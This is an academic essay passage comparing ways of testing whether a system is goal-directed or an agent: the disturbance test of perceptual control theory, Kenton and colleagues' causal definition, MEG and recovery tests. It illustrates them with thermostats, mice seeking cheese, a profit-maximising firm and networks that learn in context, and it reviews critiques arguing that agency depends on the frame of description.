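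Control in this sense is a relation between a device and its surroundings. Reversing the heater destroys that relation, so the thermostat's failure afterwards is not evidence of what it was doing before. IAPCT (2022), the association for perceptual control theory, compares the thermostat with a person who works towards marriage despite disapproving parents and rival suitors. Both act to bring something to a particular state and keep other influences from moving it away.

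Kenton and colleagues deny only that a thermostat would change its policy if heating had a different effect, not that it controls temperature. They and the control theorists therefore agree about what the thermostat will do in every experiment described here. We need the control theorists' result to predict whether the room will stay warm tonight, and the causal result to predict whether the thermostat will find another way to warm it when heating stops working.

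MEG supports neither side. Suppose the thermostat can either warm or cool the room, and the electrician swaps the two. The thermostat chose the right direction every time before the swap and the wrong one every time afterwards, so it scores 0.69 in both cases. With the adjustment for policies that do worse than random, the score after the swap becomes −0.69. This would correctly reflect that the room is getting further from 20 °C, but it would not show whether the thermostat was an agent before the swap.

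### Disturbances in causal terms

In a causal model of the heated room, the disturbance, the heater's output and the temperature are ordinary variables. Opening the window one time sets the disturbance to −5 and leaves the thermostat's policy unchanged, so it is an object-level intervention.

The disturbance then affects the temperature in two ways. Cold air lowers it directly, and the lower reading makes the heater raise it again. The disturbance test separates these effects by comparing the temperature when the heater can respond with the temperature measured, or predicted from physics, when the heater's output is held constant. After three minutes, the direct effect is −5 degrees and the effect through the heater is +4.75, for a total of −0.25. In these terms, a system controls a variable if the effect through the system nearly cancels the direct effect.

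The test for the controlled variable neither changes the thermostat's policy nor requires it to change. It concerns only ordinary variables, whereas the causal definition depends on arrows between mechanisms. A system can therefore pass either test and fail the other.

The same physical act can serve in either test. Kenton and colleagues observe that setting a variable's value is equivalent to changing its mechanism in a way that can't affect any other mechanism. Which kind of intervention an act is therefore depends on whether the policy has a chance to respond. Opening the window once without warning only sets a value, but opening it at eight every evening for a month changes a mechanism, and a thermostat that learns might start heating at half past seven. An ordinary thermostat would do the same thing on the thirtieth evening as on the first.

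A modeller could also leave the disturbance out of the graph. The open window would then appear as a change in the temperature's mechanism, from *b* × *o* to *b* × *o* − 5. A control theorist would still call the open window a disturbance, because one more unit of output would still add *b* degrees.

### Why the loop needs a time axis

The heater and the temperature affect each other. *To Mix or Not To Mix*, on how to evaluate psychological therapies, similarly describes a controlled variable as both a cause and a consequence of a person's actions. The causal definition doesn't allow such a loop among ordinary variables, so the loop has to be represented as a sequence in time.

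Suppose the model has separate variables for the temperature and the output at every tenth of a minute. The output at one moment affects the temperature at that moment, which affects the output at the next:

*q*(now) = *b* × *o*(now) + *d*(now)

*o*(next) = *o*(now) + 0.1 × *κ* × (*r* − *q*(now)).

Every arrow now runs from a cause to something simultaneous or later, and the arrows form no loop. While the disturbance is constant, the error shrinks by 10 per cent at each step if *b* is 1 and by 5 per cent if *b* is 0.5. If *b* is −1, it grows by 10 per cent at each step until the heater reaches its limit.

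The second equation is the thermostat's policy, and *b* doesn't appear in it. The heater's output differs between the three cases only because the temperature readings differ. The policy itself would stay the same even if the experimenter gave the thermostat a year to learn. There is therefore no arrow from the mechanism of the temperature to the policy, and the algorithm finds no agent.

### What the system has to detect

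A thermostat can cancel the effect of an open window without sensing the window. Kennaway points out that it would need a detailed model of its surroundings if it had to calculate its response from the disturbance instead. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which adopts the causal definition, lists the thermostat as a reactive system whose model of the room is implicit in its design.

The causal definition instead requires that the system be able to find out that the effects of its actions have changed, although it doesn't need to perceive the cause. The mouse can learn to turn the other way without feeling the ice, as long as it can relate the direction it chose to whether it got the cheese. A thermostat also senses the results of its own switching, but it can't use them to revise its rule. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which sets out a theory of agency for AI systems,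 denies that the thermostat is an agent partly for this reason.

The difference is easier to see in a system that passes both tests. *Control blindness*, a paper on the mistakes people make about each other's intentions, gives the example of a person in a shower who turns the hot water handle to keep the water comfortably warm. If the supply suddenly gets colder, the person turns the handle until the water is warm again, without needing to know why it got cold. This is enough to pass the disturbance test. Suppose a plumber then connects the pipes the wrong way round. The person will first turn the handle the usual way and get colder water, but will soon start turning it the other way. The recovery test and MEG would also give positive results for someone who did this reliably.

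With a person, the experimenter can also describe the new plumbing in advance. Kenton and colleagues note that ordinary language makes it easy to tell people that their actions will have different consequences. A mouse can learn this only by playing more rounds. If the cheese moves and the mouse still goes right, it may have a fixed habit or may not have had enough time to learn. A negative result under the causal definition is therefore convincing only if the experimenter has reason to think the system could have detected the change.

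### A firm that maximises profit

Some systems adapt their policy without keeping anything at a reference level. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a firm that sets its price to maximise profit, and would change it if it knew its customers had become more or less sensitive to price.

Suppose each unit costs the firm £2 to make and it sells 100 − 10 × price units a day. Its profit is then

(price − 2) × (100 − 10 × price),

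which is highest at a price of £6, with 40 sales and £160 of profit. Now suppose customers become twice as sensitive to price, so that sales are 100 − 20 × price. The firm would sell nothing at £6. Once it learns of the change, its best price is £3.50, with 30 sales and £45 of profit. The firm has adapted its policy, so it passes the causal definition. But price, sales and profit have all moved.

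A disturbance to the firm's profit, by contrast, doesn't change its price. If the government pays the firm an extra £50 a day whatever it does, the best price is still £6 and profit rises from £160 to £210. Profit rises by the full £50, as it would if nothing opposed the disturbance, so the firm doesn't control its profit. A firm that held its profit at £160 would have to give up the extra £50, for example by cutting the price to about £3.76. The maximising firm therefore responds to a change of mechanism but not to a disturbance to its profit, while the thermostat cancels disturbances and never changes its policy.

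A control theorist could reply that the experimenter has disturbed the wrong variable. Suppose the firm finds the best price by making small changes and moving the price in whichever direction raises profit. At the best price, a small change barely affects profit, so the slope of profit against price is zero. If the cost per unit rises to £3, the slope at £6 becomes positive, and the firm raises its price to £6.50, where the slope is zero again. The firm is keeping the slope near a reference level of zero.

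This reply works only if the firm senses the slope. Another firm might reach £6.50 by putting the new cost into a formula, and then its control would depend on the formula being right. To tell the two apart, the experimenter could give each firm false sales figures and see which one changed its price.

The firm that follows the slope has a fixed rule, like the thermostat, but it counts as adapting because its price is its policy and the slope rule is how it learns. One could describe the thermostat the same way, with each minute as a round and the heater's output as the policy. If the heater became half as effective, the thermostat would settle on a higher output, which would look like a revised policy.

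Even under this description, the causal definition separates the two systems, because a terminal edge requires the response to stop when the action no longer affects anything. If the firm's price had no effect on its profit, the slope would be zero at any level of profit, and the firm would not change its price. If the heater had no effect on the room, and the experimenter kept the room at 18 °C on some evenings and 22 °C on others, the heater's output would climb to its limit on the cold evenings and fall to zero on the warm ones. The heater would still respond to a temperature it couldn't change, so the edge is not terminal and the algorithm finds no decision.

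## Do the tests identify the same goal?

The person in the shower passes every test, but each test describes the goal in a different form. The disturbance test gives a variable and its reference level, such as water at 38 °C. The causal definition gives a utility node, perhaps comfort. MEG gives the utility function that best predicts how the person turns the handle. A recovery test gives a set of target states, such as all states in which the water is between 37 and 39 °C.

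Translating between these forms loses or adds information. The utility functions −(*q* − 38)² and −|*q* − 38| both have their maximum at the same reference level, 38 degrees. But a person with the first would rather have water that is always 2 degrees off than water that is 4 degrees off half the time and exactly right the other half, while a person with the second would be indifferent. The disturbance test can't distinguish these two people. The profit-maximising firm has a utility function but no reference level, because there is no level of profit at which it would stop. A target set doesn't rank the states inside it or the states outside it.

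A more serious disagreement arises when two tests pick out different variables.

### Pushing the mouse and moving the cheese

Suppose a mouse is eating cheese on a long shelf, 60 cm from the left-hand wall. An experimenter moves the mouse 20 cm to the right, and it walks back. Its position looks like a controlled variable with a reference level of 60 cm. The experimenter then moves the cheese instead of the mouse.

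| What the experimenter does | Position if the mouse stays put | Final position | Distance from cheese if the mouse stays put | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the mouse 20 cm right | 80 cm | 60 cm | 20 cm | 0 cm |
| Moves the cheese 30 cm right | 60 cm | 90 cm | 30 cm | 0 cm |
| Does both | 80 cm | 90 cm | 10 cm | 0 cm |

Pushing the mouse changes its position and its distance from the cheese by the same amount, so the push can't show which of the two the mouse controls. Moving the cheese changes only the distance. The mouse then leaves its old position to bring the distance back to zero, so distance is the better candidate for the controlled variable. When the experimenter does both, the mouse even walks further in the direction of the push.

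The mouse may still control its position as a means of staying close to the cheese, with a reference level that depends on where the cheese is. To find out, the experimenter could put an airtight cover over the shelf's contents, so that the mouse can neither see nor smell the cheese, and then push the mouse. If the mouse returns to the same spot, it is controlling its position, at least for now. Staying close to the cheese may also be a means to something else. If the experimenter replaces the cheese with a wax copy and the mouse soon loses interest, it was probably staying close in order to eat.

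A recovery test has the same difficulty. On a graph of the mouse's position against the cheese's position, the target set is the diagonal line where the two are equal. An experimenter who only pushes the mouse finds a single point on that line. The line would also be the same if a motor carried the cheese to the mouse. Kenton and colleagues similarly object that Flint's account does not specify which part of an optimising system is the agent. Holding the mouse still would distinguish the two cases here, because the gap would then close only if the cheese moved.

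### Moving the cheese and cutting the link

Moving the cheese resembles a step in the search for terminal edges, the links that mark what a policy responds to for its own sake. In that step, a coin toss cuts the link from the mouse's position to the cheese. Both interventions remove the mouse's reason for being in its old place, unless it valued the place for its own sake.

However, moving the cheese only changes which position brings food, whereas the cut makes every position equally good. The mouse should resist being pushed from its new position after the cheese moves, but it should have no reason to resist after the cut, once it has learned about the coin. An experimenter could combine the two methods by feeding the mouse at random for a week and then pushing it. If it still came back, either it valued the place for itself or it had not yet learned that the place no longer affected its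 food.

The mouse also needs different abilities to respond to the two interventions. If it can see the cheese move, it can follow using the policy it already has. A toy mouse that steers towards anything yellow would follow the cheese equally well, and a control theorist could say that it controls its distance from yellow things. But the toy, like the thermostat, has a fixed rule and would keep steering towards the cheese after the cut, so it has no goal under the causal definition.

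### Means and ends in a control hierarchy

Powers's theory allows for means by arranging control loops in a hierarchy. A higher loop acts by changing the reference levels of the loops below it, rather than by moving muscles directly. For example, the distance loop may change the reference level for the mouse's position.

Marken (1990), in *Spreadsheet analysis of a hierarchical control system model of behavior*, built a working example with three levels of four loops each. Each bottom loop senses one quantity in the environment. Each middle loop perceives a sum of those four signals, some with a minus sign. Most of the top loops perceive whether a relationship holds between two of the sums, such as whether one is larger than the other. The user enters the reference levels for the top loops, which Marken describes as the ultimate goals of the hierarchy. When the user changes the disturbances,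 the bottom loops change their outputs until the perceptions at every level match their reference levels again.

An observer who ran the disturbance test on this model could therefore find controlled variables at all three levels. While the top-level goals stay the same, the means can be as steady as the ends.

Marken measures control by a stability factor, the variance expected without control divided by the variance observed. This is normally about 1 for a variable that nothing controls. In the spreadsheet, though, sums that no loop controls often score close to 150, because they closely resemble sums that a loop does control. The controlled sums score two to three times higher. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence of control, and the experimenter has to compare several candidates to find the controlled variable.

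The same problem arises outside simulations, for example in typing. In *The Hierarchical Behavior of Perception*, Marken (1991) points out that an observer could show that a typist controls letter sequences, key presses and finger movements, but would struggle to show that the typist controls some of these in order to control others. The click of each key may be only a side effect if the typist just wants to feel the key reach the bottom.

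### What the experiments on people show

Marken looks for levels of control in the timing of people's responses, since a lower loop has to work faster than the loop that directs it. In a demonstration that Powers and two colleagues described in 1960, a participant holds one arm straight out and tries to lower it as fast as possible when the experimenter briefly pushes the hand down. The arm always pushes up before it goes down, and muscle recordings show that this is an active response, not elasticity. On Marken's interpretation, a fast loop is still holding the arm at its old position until a slower loop changes the fast loop's reference level. Here the arm's position does look like a means, because the person briefly resists a movement that they want to make.

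In another experiment, Marken and Powers reversed the connection between a computer mouse and a cursor while people were tracking a target. This is the electrician's rewiring with a person in place of the thermostat. At first, both the participant and a simple control model corrected errors in the wrong direction, so the errors grew faster and faster. After about half a second, the participant's behaviour changed abruptly and their error shrank, while the model's error kept growing.

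Marken concludes that a slower, higher loop controls the relationship between mouse and cursor. The experiment is good evidence for two processes with different speeds, but it is a less clear example of means and ends than the arm. With the connection reversed, the fast loop would drive the cursor away from any fixed reference level, so a new reference level wouldn't help, and the hand has to start correcting in the opposite direction. People presumably make this change to keep the cursor on the target, which would make the slower process a means to the faster one's goal.

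*Motor Control as the Control of Perception* (Marken, Mansell and Khatib, 2013) reports a later experiment that used the same action for three different goals. The researchers showed 16 students an animation of shapes that moved in a circle and changed size. The students had to press a button after each disturbance to keep the shape a circle, the motion clockwise, or the sizes in the order small, medium, large. The researchers excluded two students who had scored below chance on several trials.

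When each frame lasted 50 milliseconds, the other 14 students controlled shape best and sequence worst. Control of motion improved as the frames lengthened to 100 and then 200 milliseconds, but control of sequence improved significantly only between 200 and 450 milliseconds. Because the button press was always the same, Marken and colleagues attribute the difference to the time it takes to perceive each aspect. This supports separate levels of perception, but it doesn't show that people control one level in order to control another, because the students were told to control only one aspect at a time.

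The experimenter can check more directly by disturbing the suspected end and seeing whether the suspected means gets a new reference level. Moving the cheese changes the position that the mouse defends, but pushing the mouse doesn't change the distance that it defends. Typing has the same asymmetry. Marken notes that a typist can still produce "hello" after switching to a different keyboard layout, which requires different finger movements. Marken's *Perceptual organization of behavior* (1986) similarly reports that people using two handles to keep the distances between two pairs of lines constant could still do so when the connection between their actions and the result changed.

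Some regularities in behaviour are neither goals nor means to a goal. In Marken's *Degrees of Freedom in Behavior*, people controlled a cursor's position in two dimensions, and certain disturbances made their movements look coordinated along a single dimension. For example, if a disturbance keeps pushing a cursor up and to the right by equal amounts, the hand has to move diagonally to cancel it, and an observer might take the diagonal for the goal. If the diagonal were the goal, a disturbance in one dimension should also produce a correction in the other, but this happened only when the two dimensions of action and perception were already linked. A model with two independent control loops accurately reproduced the participants' behaviour.

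### Why MEG can favour the means

Terminal edges distinguish means from ends directly, provided the model includes the end as a variable. For the mouse on the ice that can't see the cheese, they identify getting the cheese as the goal, not position. MEG scores position at least as high as getting the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove this in Theorem 4.1 for any intermediate variables that screen off the final target from the decisions, meaning that once we know the intermediate variables, knowing the decisions gives no further information about the target.

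This mouse's chance of getting the cheese depends only on where it ends up. The chance is 0.9 on the right-hand square and 0.1 on the left-hand one, whichever way the mouse meant to go. An observer can therefore replace a utility function that gives 1 for cheese and 0 for no cheese with one that gives 0.9 for the right-hand square and 0.1 for the left-hand one, and every policy will have the same expected utility as before.

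The same replacement works for any utility function over the final target. Each intermediate state gets the average utility of what follows from it, and this average doesn't depend on the policy. Every model of behaviour that MEG can build from the target can therefore also be built from the intermediate variables. The best model built from the intermediate variables must then predict the behaviour at least as well as the best one built from the target.

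The score for the means can also be strictly higher. Suppose there is no ice and the mouse can choose any of three squares. The middle and right-hand squares each have cheese with probability 0.9, and the left-hand one with probability 0.1. A mouse that always goes right scores ln 3, or about 1.10, for position, because a utility function can reward the right-hand square alone. For cheese, the score is ln 3 − ln 2, or about 0.41, because the middle and right-hand squares are equally likely to have cheese and the best model gives each a probability of 1/2. Yet the mouse may care only about cheese and go right out of habit.

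MacDermott and colleagues call such means pseudo-terminal goals, and they see an advantage in them, because an observer needn't wait for the final outcome to find evidence of a goal. If tomorrow's state screens off next week's, an agent that is goal-directed towards next week's outcomes must also look goal-directed towards tomorrow's. But the observer can't conclude that the highest-scoring variable is the one the agent ultimately cares about.

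The theorem stops applying to position alone if the mouse can see the cheese. Its choice now reveals where the cheese is, even to someone who knows which square the mouse ended up on. Suppose there are two squares and no ice, the cheese is equally often on each side, and the mouse always goes to it. The mouse then goes left and right equally often, so no utility function over position alone predicts its choices better than chance. The mouse scores zero for position and 0.69 for cheese. As on the shelf, varying the cheese's location distinguishes the means from the end. If the observer scores utility functions over position and cheese location together, the theorem applies again and the score returns to 0.69.

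### Seeking and avoiding

Two tests can also identify the same variable but give different answers about which way the system is trying to move it. MEG gives the same score to a mouse that approaches the cheese 20 per cent of the time as to one that approaches it 80 per cent of the time. This is because some of MEG's models approach the cheese less often than random choice would, and one of these fits the first mouse as well as another model fits the second.

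MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the performance is to be an accident, and that getting very little cheese can be as unlikely as getting a lot. The sign of the best *β* still shows the direction, since the best *β* is ln 2 for the mouse that seeks cheese and −ln 2 for the one that avoids it. With their suggested adjustment for policies that do worse than random, the avoiding mouse would score −0.19 for a utility function that rewards cheese and 0.19 for one that rewards its absence. Choosing the utility function with the higher score would then identify the direction as well as the variable.

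A terminal edge alone doesn't give the direction either. Both mice change their policy when the cheese usually appears on the other side, one to follow it and the other to avoid it. The causal definition assumes that agents maximise their utility, so the modeller has to fix the direction in the utility node, by giving cheese a higher value than no cheese for the first mouse and a lower value for the second.

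The reference level for the distance between the mouse on the shelf and the cheese already shows whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or avoiding it. The mouse is seeking the cheese if it keeps the distance at zero, and avoiding it if it backs away whenever the cheese comes within 50 cm. In the second case, the experimenter should also move the cheese further away. If the mouse does nothing, it is controlling the distance from only one side, and 50 cm is a minimum rather than a value it returns to from both directions.

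## How much do the verdicts depend on how the system is described?

Before running any of the tests, an experimenter has to decide what belongs to the system, where one trial ends and the next begins, and which variables to measure. Changing any of these decisions can change the verdict, even if the system stays the same.

### Including the designers

A thermostat on its own is not an agent under the causal definition, but Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat together with its designers as one, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known that the heater would cool the room. Similarly, if a network's actions had had different effects during reinforcement learning, the training would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the training process an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

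The two verdicts on the thermostat are compatible because they concern different periods. One is about whether the installed thermostat would change its rule if the electrician came tomorrow, and the other is about whether the factory would have shipped a different device if heaters had always cooled rooms.

Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they think it reveals something important about simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This also means that a verdict of "not an agent" doesn't show that a system is harmless or aimless, because a trained policy can go on pursuing whatever its training selected for, as long as its actions keep their usual effects.

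The drawback of including the creation process is that almost every artefact becomes part of an agent. A plumber who picks a rock to fit a pipe would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock together are an agent. So are a doorstop and its manufacturer. Including the creation process therefore separates designed things from accidents, but it doesn't separate a thermostat from a doorstop. The disturbance test does separate them, and it gives the same result whoever made the thermostat. MEG also scores the policy without regard to its origin.

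### A network that learns without changing its weights

Kenton and colleagues exclude the trained policy because its parameters are frozen. However, some networks with frozen parameters still change their behaviour after a few trials, because their input includes a record of what has happened so far. The context window is the amount of this input a network can use at once.

Suppose a network takes the mouse's place on the ice. Its context window holds the last 50 rounds, including the direction it chose in each and whether it got the cheese. When the experimenter moves the cheese to the left, the network starts going left after several rounds. Has its policy changed?

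The rule that turns the whole record into the next move has stayed the same. But in the repeated game, a policy is the rule for a single round. Kenton and colleagues require that the player can revise this rule based on earlier rounds, but they don't say where the player has to store what it has learned.

The paper's own example of the gambler's problem supports the same conclusion. An algorithm that chooses between levers is usually a fixed program, and only its record of past payouts changes. The paper's procedure still identifies the algorithm's choice as a decision and the payout as its utility. A network with fixed weights and the same record in its context window is also fixed apart from that record, so rounds within one context should count as the repeated trials in which a policy can change.

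Even a very simple rule can meet this condition. Suppose a player follows the rule "repeat your last direction if it got you the cheese, and otherwise switch". Going right succeeds with probability 0.7 and going left with probability 0.3. After going right, the player stays on the right with probability 0.7, and after going left, the player switches to the right with probability 0.7. The player therefore goes right in 70 per cent of rounds, and after the cheese moves, goes left in 70 per cent. If the experimenter instead carries the player to the right-hand square in every round, the rule eventually chooses each direction half the time, wherever the cheese usually is.

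The response to the cheese stops when the player's choice has no effect, so the arrow is terminal. The thermostat failed at this point because its heater kept responding to a temperature it couldn't change. The algorithm therefore classifies one line of code that remembers a single round as an agent.

The verdict on the network reverses if the experimenter counts a whole context as one round. Suppose every game has 50 moves and begins with an empty context. The policy is then the rule that turns everything seen so far in the game into the next move. This rule stays the same from the first game to the thousandth, however the experimenter changes the ice between games. No arrow therefore runs to the policy, and the algorithm finds no agent.

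The move-by-move description seems to suit the definition better, because the definition depends on whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. Under that description, a fixed-weight policy that reacts only to its current observation is not an agent, but one that adapts within its context is an agent with respect to the changes it can detect there. Fifty rounds are enough to notice that one direction succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the other 30, but far too few to tell 52.5 per cent from 47.5.

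A network that can read might not need any trials, because someone could describe the new effects at the start of the context, as they would to a person. A description given before all the rounds can shape the policy for those rounds, but one given during a round is another observation, which the network could respond to with a fixed rule such as "go left when told that the floor is reversed".

### One mouse, two drawings

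MacDermott and colleagues base an objection on this difference between observing something and adapting to it. They argue that the same causal model can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and that a system counts as an agent under the causal definition only in the version with them. Their example is the mouse without ice, which sees where the cheese is and goes to it.

In one causal graph, the cheese's location, the mouse's direction and whether the mouse eats are ordinary variables. The location affects the direction, and both affect whether the mouse eats. The mouse's rule, "go where the cheese is", is fixed. There are no arrows between mechanisms, so the algorithm finds no agent.

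In the other drawing, the cheese's location is a mechanism, because it determines which direction leads to food. The mouse's policy is either "left" or "right", and it depends on the location. This dependence gives an arrow between mechanisms, so the algorithm finds an agent, although the mouse does the same thing in both drawings.

This is correct as a point about the formalism. The algorithm checks that the arrows fit the modeller's division into ordinary variables and mechanisms, but it gives no way to choose between two divisions that both fit. Ryan Carey, who has worked with Everitt on causal models of incentives, wrote in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' online summary that the definition works well when the variables divide neatly in this way. MEG needs no such division, so relabelling the variables doesn't affect it.

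The best reply is that the labels reflect a difference in timing. A mechanism is settled before the policy is chosen and stays the same for all the rounds that the policy governs. An ordinary variable can take a new value in each round, after the policy is in place. The two drawings therefore describe different experiments, and different mice succeed in them:

| | Cheese changes sides at random every round, in plain view | Cheese stays on one side for weeks, hidden until the mouse has chosen |
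|---|---|---|
| Mouse that follows what it sees and never learns | Always gets the cheese | Gets it only if its habits happen to suit |
| Mouse that learns but can't see | Gets it half the time | Gets it every time, once it has learned |

If the cheese is visible and stays on one side, both drawings seem to fit. The experimenter can then move the cheese for a single round without warning. A mouse that changes direction in that round must be observing the cheese. If it changes direction only after the cheese has been in the new place for several rounds, the cheese's usual location has shaped its policy.

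An example from Kenton and colleagues shows that the labels can carry information. Langlois and Everitt had earlier studied a learning system whose actions a human can override. Their graph showed the policy as an ordinary variable with an arrow from the override, so a reader could think the system sees each override before it acts. Kenton and colleagues redrew the policy as a mechanism. The arrow now means only that the system can adapt to how overrides generally work, without knowing whether its next action will be overridden.

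The objection also leaves out one requirement for an arrow to be terminal. The mouse has to stop responding to the cheese's location once it learns that the experimenter will carry the mouse to the same square every time. The first drawing doesn't show whether it would stop, and the drawing would fit a toy that steers towards anything yellow equally well. The missing case could be added by giving the location variable an extra value, "the mouse ends up on the right whatever it does". The objection would then apply again, but to a model that amounts to a much stronger claim about the mouse.

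The reply works well when the policy is fixed at a clear moment, but many systems have no such moment, or have several. If the cheese changes sides every ten rounds, a mouse that learns in three rounds can adapt to each change, but for a mouse that needs a hundred, the changes are noise. A network that learns in context has at least three candidate periods: the current move, the context and the training. Experimenters who agree on the period can settle by experiment which drawing is right, but the causal model doesn't determine which period to use, so a verdict under the causal definition is incomplete unless it states the period.

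### Leaving variables out

Kenton and colleagues accept that their verdicts also depend on which variables the model includes. If the model omits a utility, the algorithm labels the direct causes of that utility as utilities. Suppose the model of the mouse on the ice leaves out the cheese. The mouse still adapts to the slipperiness of the floor, but its position now has no consequences in the model. The algorithm therefore labels position as the utility, as if the mouse valued the right-hand square for its own sake. Similarly, if the model omits a decision, the algorithm labels the direct effects of that decision as decisions.

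They illustrate this with a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The designer would draw it differently if the manufacturer interpreted blueprints by another convention, or if people measured temperature on another scale. Three modellers who include different variables get three different labels for the thermometer:

| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
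|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Decision | Chance variable | Utility |
| Thermometer and reading | Omitted | Decision | Utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer | Decision | Utility | Omitted |

Kenton and colleagues find all three graphs reasonable. Someone decided to make this kind of thermometer, and the blueprint was meant to produce it. The graphs are compatible if "utility" means a utility among the variables listed. Adding a variable can show that an apparent end was only a means, as adding the reading does for the thermometer.

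They also offer some advice on choosing variables. The experimenter should know how to measure and set each variable and its mechanism. A variable's values should cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. Following this advice excludes badly formed models, but all three thermometer models could satisfy it, so a modeller can't use it to find out what is missing.

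A poor choice of variables can produce a high MEG score for a pointless goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score when the target variables are its own actions, if the set of utility functions is rich enough. For example, a mouse that alternates between left and right regardless of where the cheese is scores 0.69 per round for a utility function that rewards alternating.

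The score also depends on how detailed the description is. Suppose a mouse always walks straight to the cheese. If the observer records only "left" or "right", the mouse scores at most ln 2, or 0.69. If the observer records its heading to the nearest 10 degrees, and only one heading leads to the cheese, it scores ln 36, or 3.58. Conversely, a strongly goal-directed system can score near zero if nobody measures the variable it is pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals.

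The disturbance test can find only the variables that an experimenter thinks to propose. Someone who tests whether a thermostat controls the room's humidity, brightness or noise won't find out that it controls temperature. A verdict that a system controls nothing therefore means only that none of the proposed variables passed. But an incomplete list is more likely to make the experimenter miss a goal than invent one, because a variable that the system doesn't control usually moves when disturbed. The main exceptions are variables closely related to the controlled one, such as the uncontrolled sums in Marken's spreadsheet.

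### The argument that agency is relative to a frame

David Abel and colleagues generalise from such cases in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. Largely following Barandiaran and others, they define an agent as a system that has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They then argue that judging whether a system meets each of these four conditions requires a further choice.

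The boundary between a system and its surroundings can be drawn in different places. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person's stick can count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, the boundary of a learning system could enclose its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and the optimal policy can depend on which boundary is chosen.

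A bird flapping its wings is the source of its own movement, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not. Abel and colleagues argue that how a causal model draws this distinction depends on the variables it uses, and they cite Kenton and colleagues in support.

Too many goals fit a system's behaviour. A reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, so ruling out meaningless goals takes an extra principle, such as a preference for simple goals. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes in its behaviour count as adaptation, as it did for the network that learned in context. Since agency requires all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is relative to the whole set of choices, which they call a reference frame.

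They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to future work. A proof would have to deal with a gap in the last step. A rock might have a goal but not be the source of its actions in one frame, and be the source of its actions but have no goal in another. Both conditions would then depend on the frame, yet the rock would not be an agent in either frame. To establish that the verdict on a system depends on the frame, a proof would have to show that the system meets all four conditions in one frame but not in another.

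Such pairs are easy to find under the causal definition. One is the thermostat described with and without its designers. Even the mouse that relearns stops being an agent if its whole life is described as a single round, because the rule that turns its entire experience into its next step never changes. But there is good reason to reject that description, since under it no animal's learning would count as a change of policy.

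Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but their argument doesn't establish this. A train's speed also depends on the frame of reference, yet its speed in one frame can be converted into its speed in another. Some verdicts about agency can also be converted between descriptions. If a utility is left out of the description, its direct causes are labelled as utilities instead, and if the round is lengthened, learning can become part of a fixed rule. Abel and colleagues ask which principles could justify a choice of frame, and suggest developing Dennett's idea of choosing the description that predicts or explains best.

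The four choices don't affect all the tests equally:

| Choice | Disturbance test | Causal definition | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Which output to block | Whether to include designers or training | Which variables are the decisions |
| Source of action | Tested by blocking the output | Found, relative to the variables | Assumed |
| Goal | Proposed, then tested | Found, relative to the variables | Proposed, or found within a chosen set |
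| Adaptation | No change of policy needed | Depends on what counts as a round | No change of policy needed |

The causal definition's verdicts depend most on how the system is described, because the same behaviour can count as learning or as a fixed rule. In the disturbance test, the experimenter's choices mostly determine which question the test answers. Once two laboratories agree on the variable, the disturbance, the output and how long to wait, they should find the same degree of control. For a recovery test, laboratories must also agree on the target and the range of perturbations.

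### The argument that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They criticise behavioural measures, mainly MEG, as well as attempts to read goals from a system's internal states.

Their simplest cases remove the mouse's influence over the outcome. In one, the grid contains no cheese. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They argue that random behaviour then can't be distinguished from pursuing a goal. They acknowledge that MEG would be zero without cheese, but argue that zero is also the highest possible score there, so every mouse is equally goal-directed.

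This is only a minor problem for MEG as a measure of evidence. If all actions lead to the same result, the mouse's behaviour is no evidence of what it wants, so the score should be zero in both cases. The cases are a stronger argument against watching a system in only one environment. An experimenter using the causal definition would put cheese back into the grid and see whether the mouse adapted.

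A harder problem is how precisely to specify the goal. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger. Adding a condition to any description of the goal makes the description narrower, but it may still fit the same behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to choose between such descriptions.

This applies to every test, because each uses a limited number of interventions. An experimenter can swap the cheese for cream cheese, or feed the mouse first, but some distinction will always remain untested. Experiments that have nothing to do with goals have the same limit. A chemist who finds that a powder dissolves in water hasn't tested it in every cup of water. Interventions can rule out particular descriptions of a goal, but they never leave exactly one.

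Rajcic and Søgaard then put two mice in the grid, each taking the other's decision into account when deciding where to go. The causal graph now contains a loop, so the usual method of calculating probabilities one variable at a time fails. Game theory has ways to handle the loop, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The modeller must also assume whether the mice are competing or cooperating.

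These difficulties mainly affect methods that have to calculate what a rational mouse would do. The causal definition allows loops between policies, but its correctness theorem still assumes that each mouse responds optimally to the other. MEG could treat the second mouse's policy as part of the environment if that policy stays fixed. The disturbance test needs no theory of either mouse's reasoning, though the experimenter may have to block one mouse to find out which one controls a variable. A quantity can be objective even if it is hard to calculate, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that failing to measure something doesn't show that it is absent.

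They argue against looking inside a system partly because different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. A goal may also depend on something outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by searching only for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to identify the task from a network's weights. That classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

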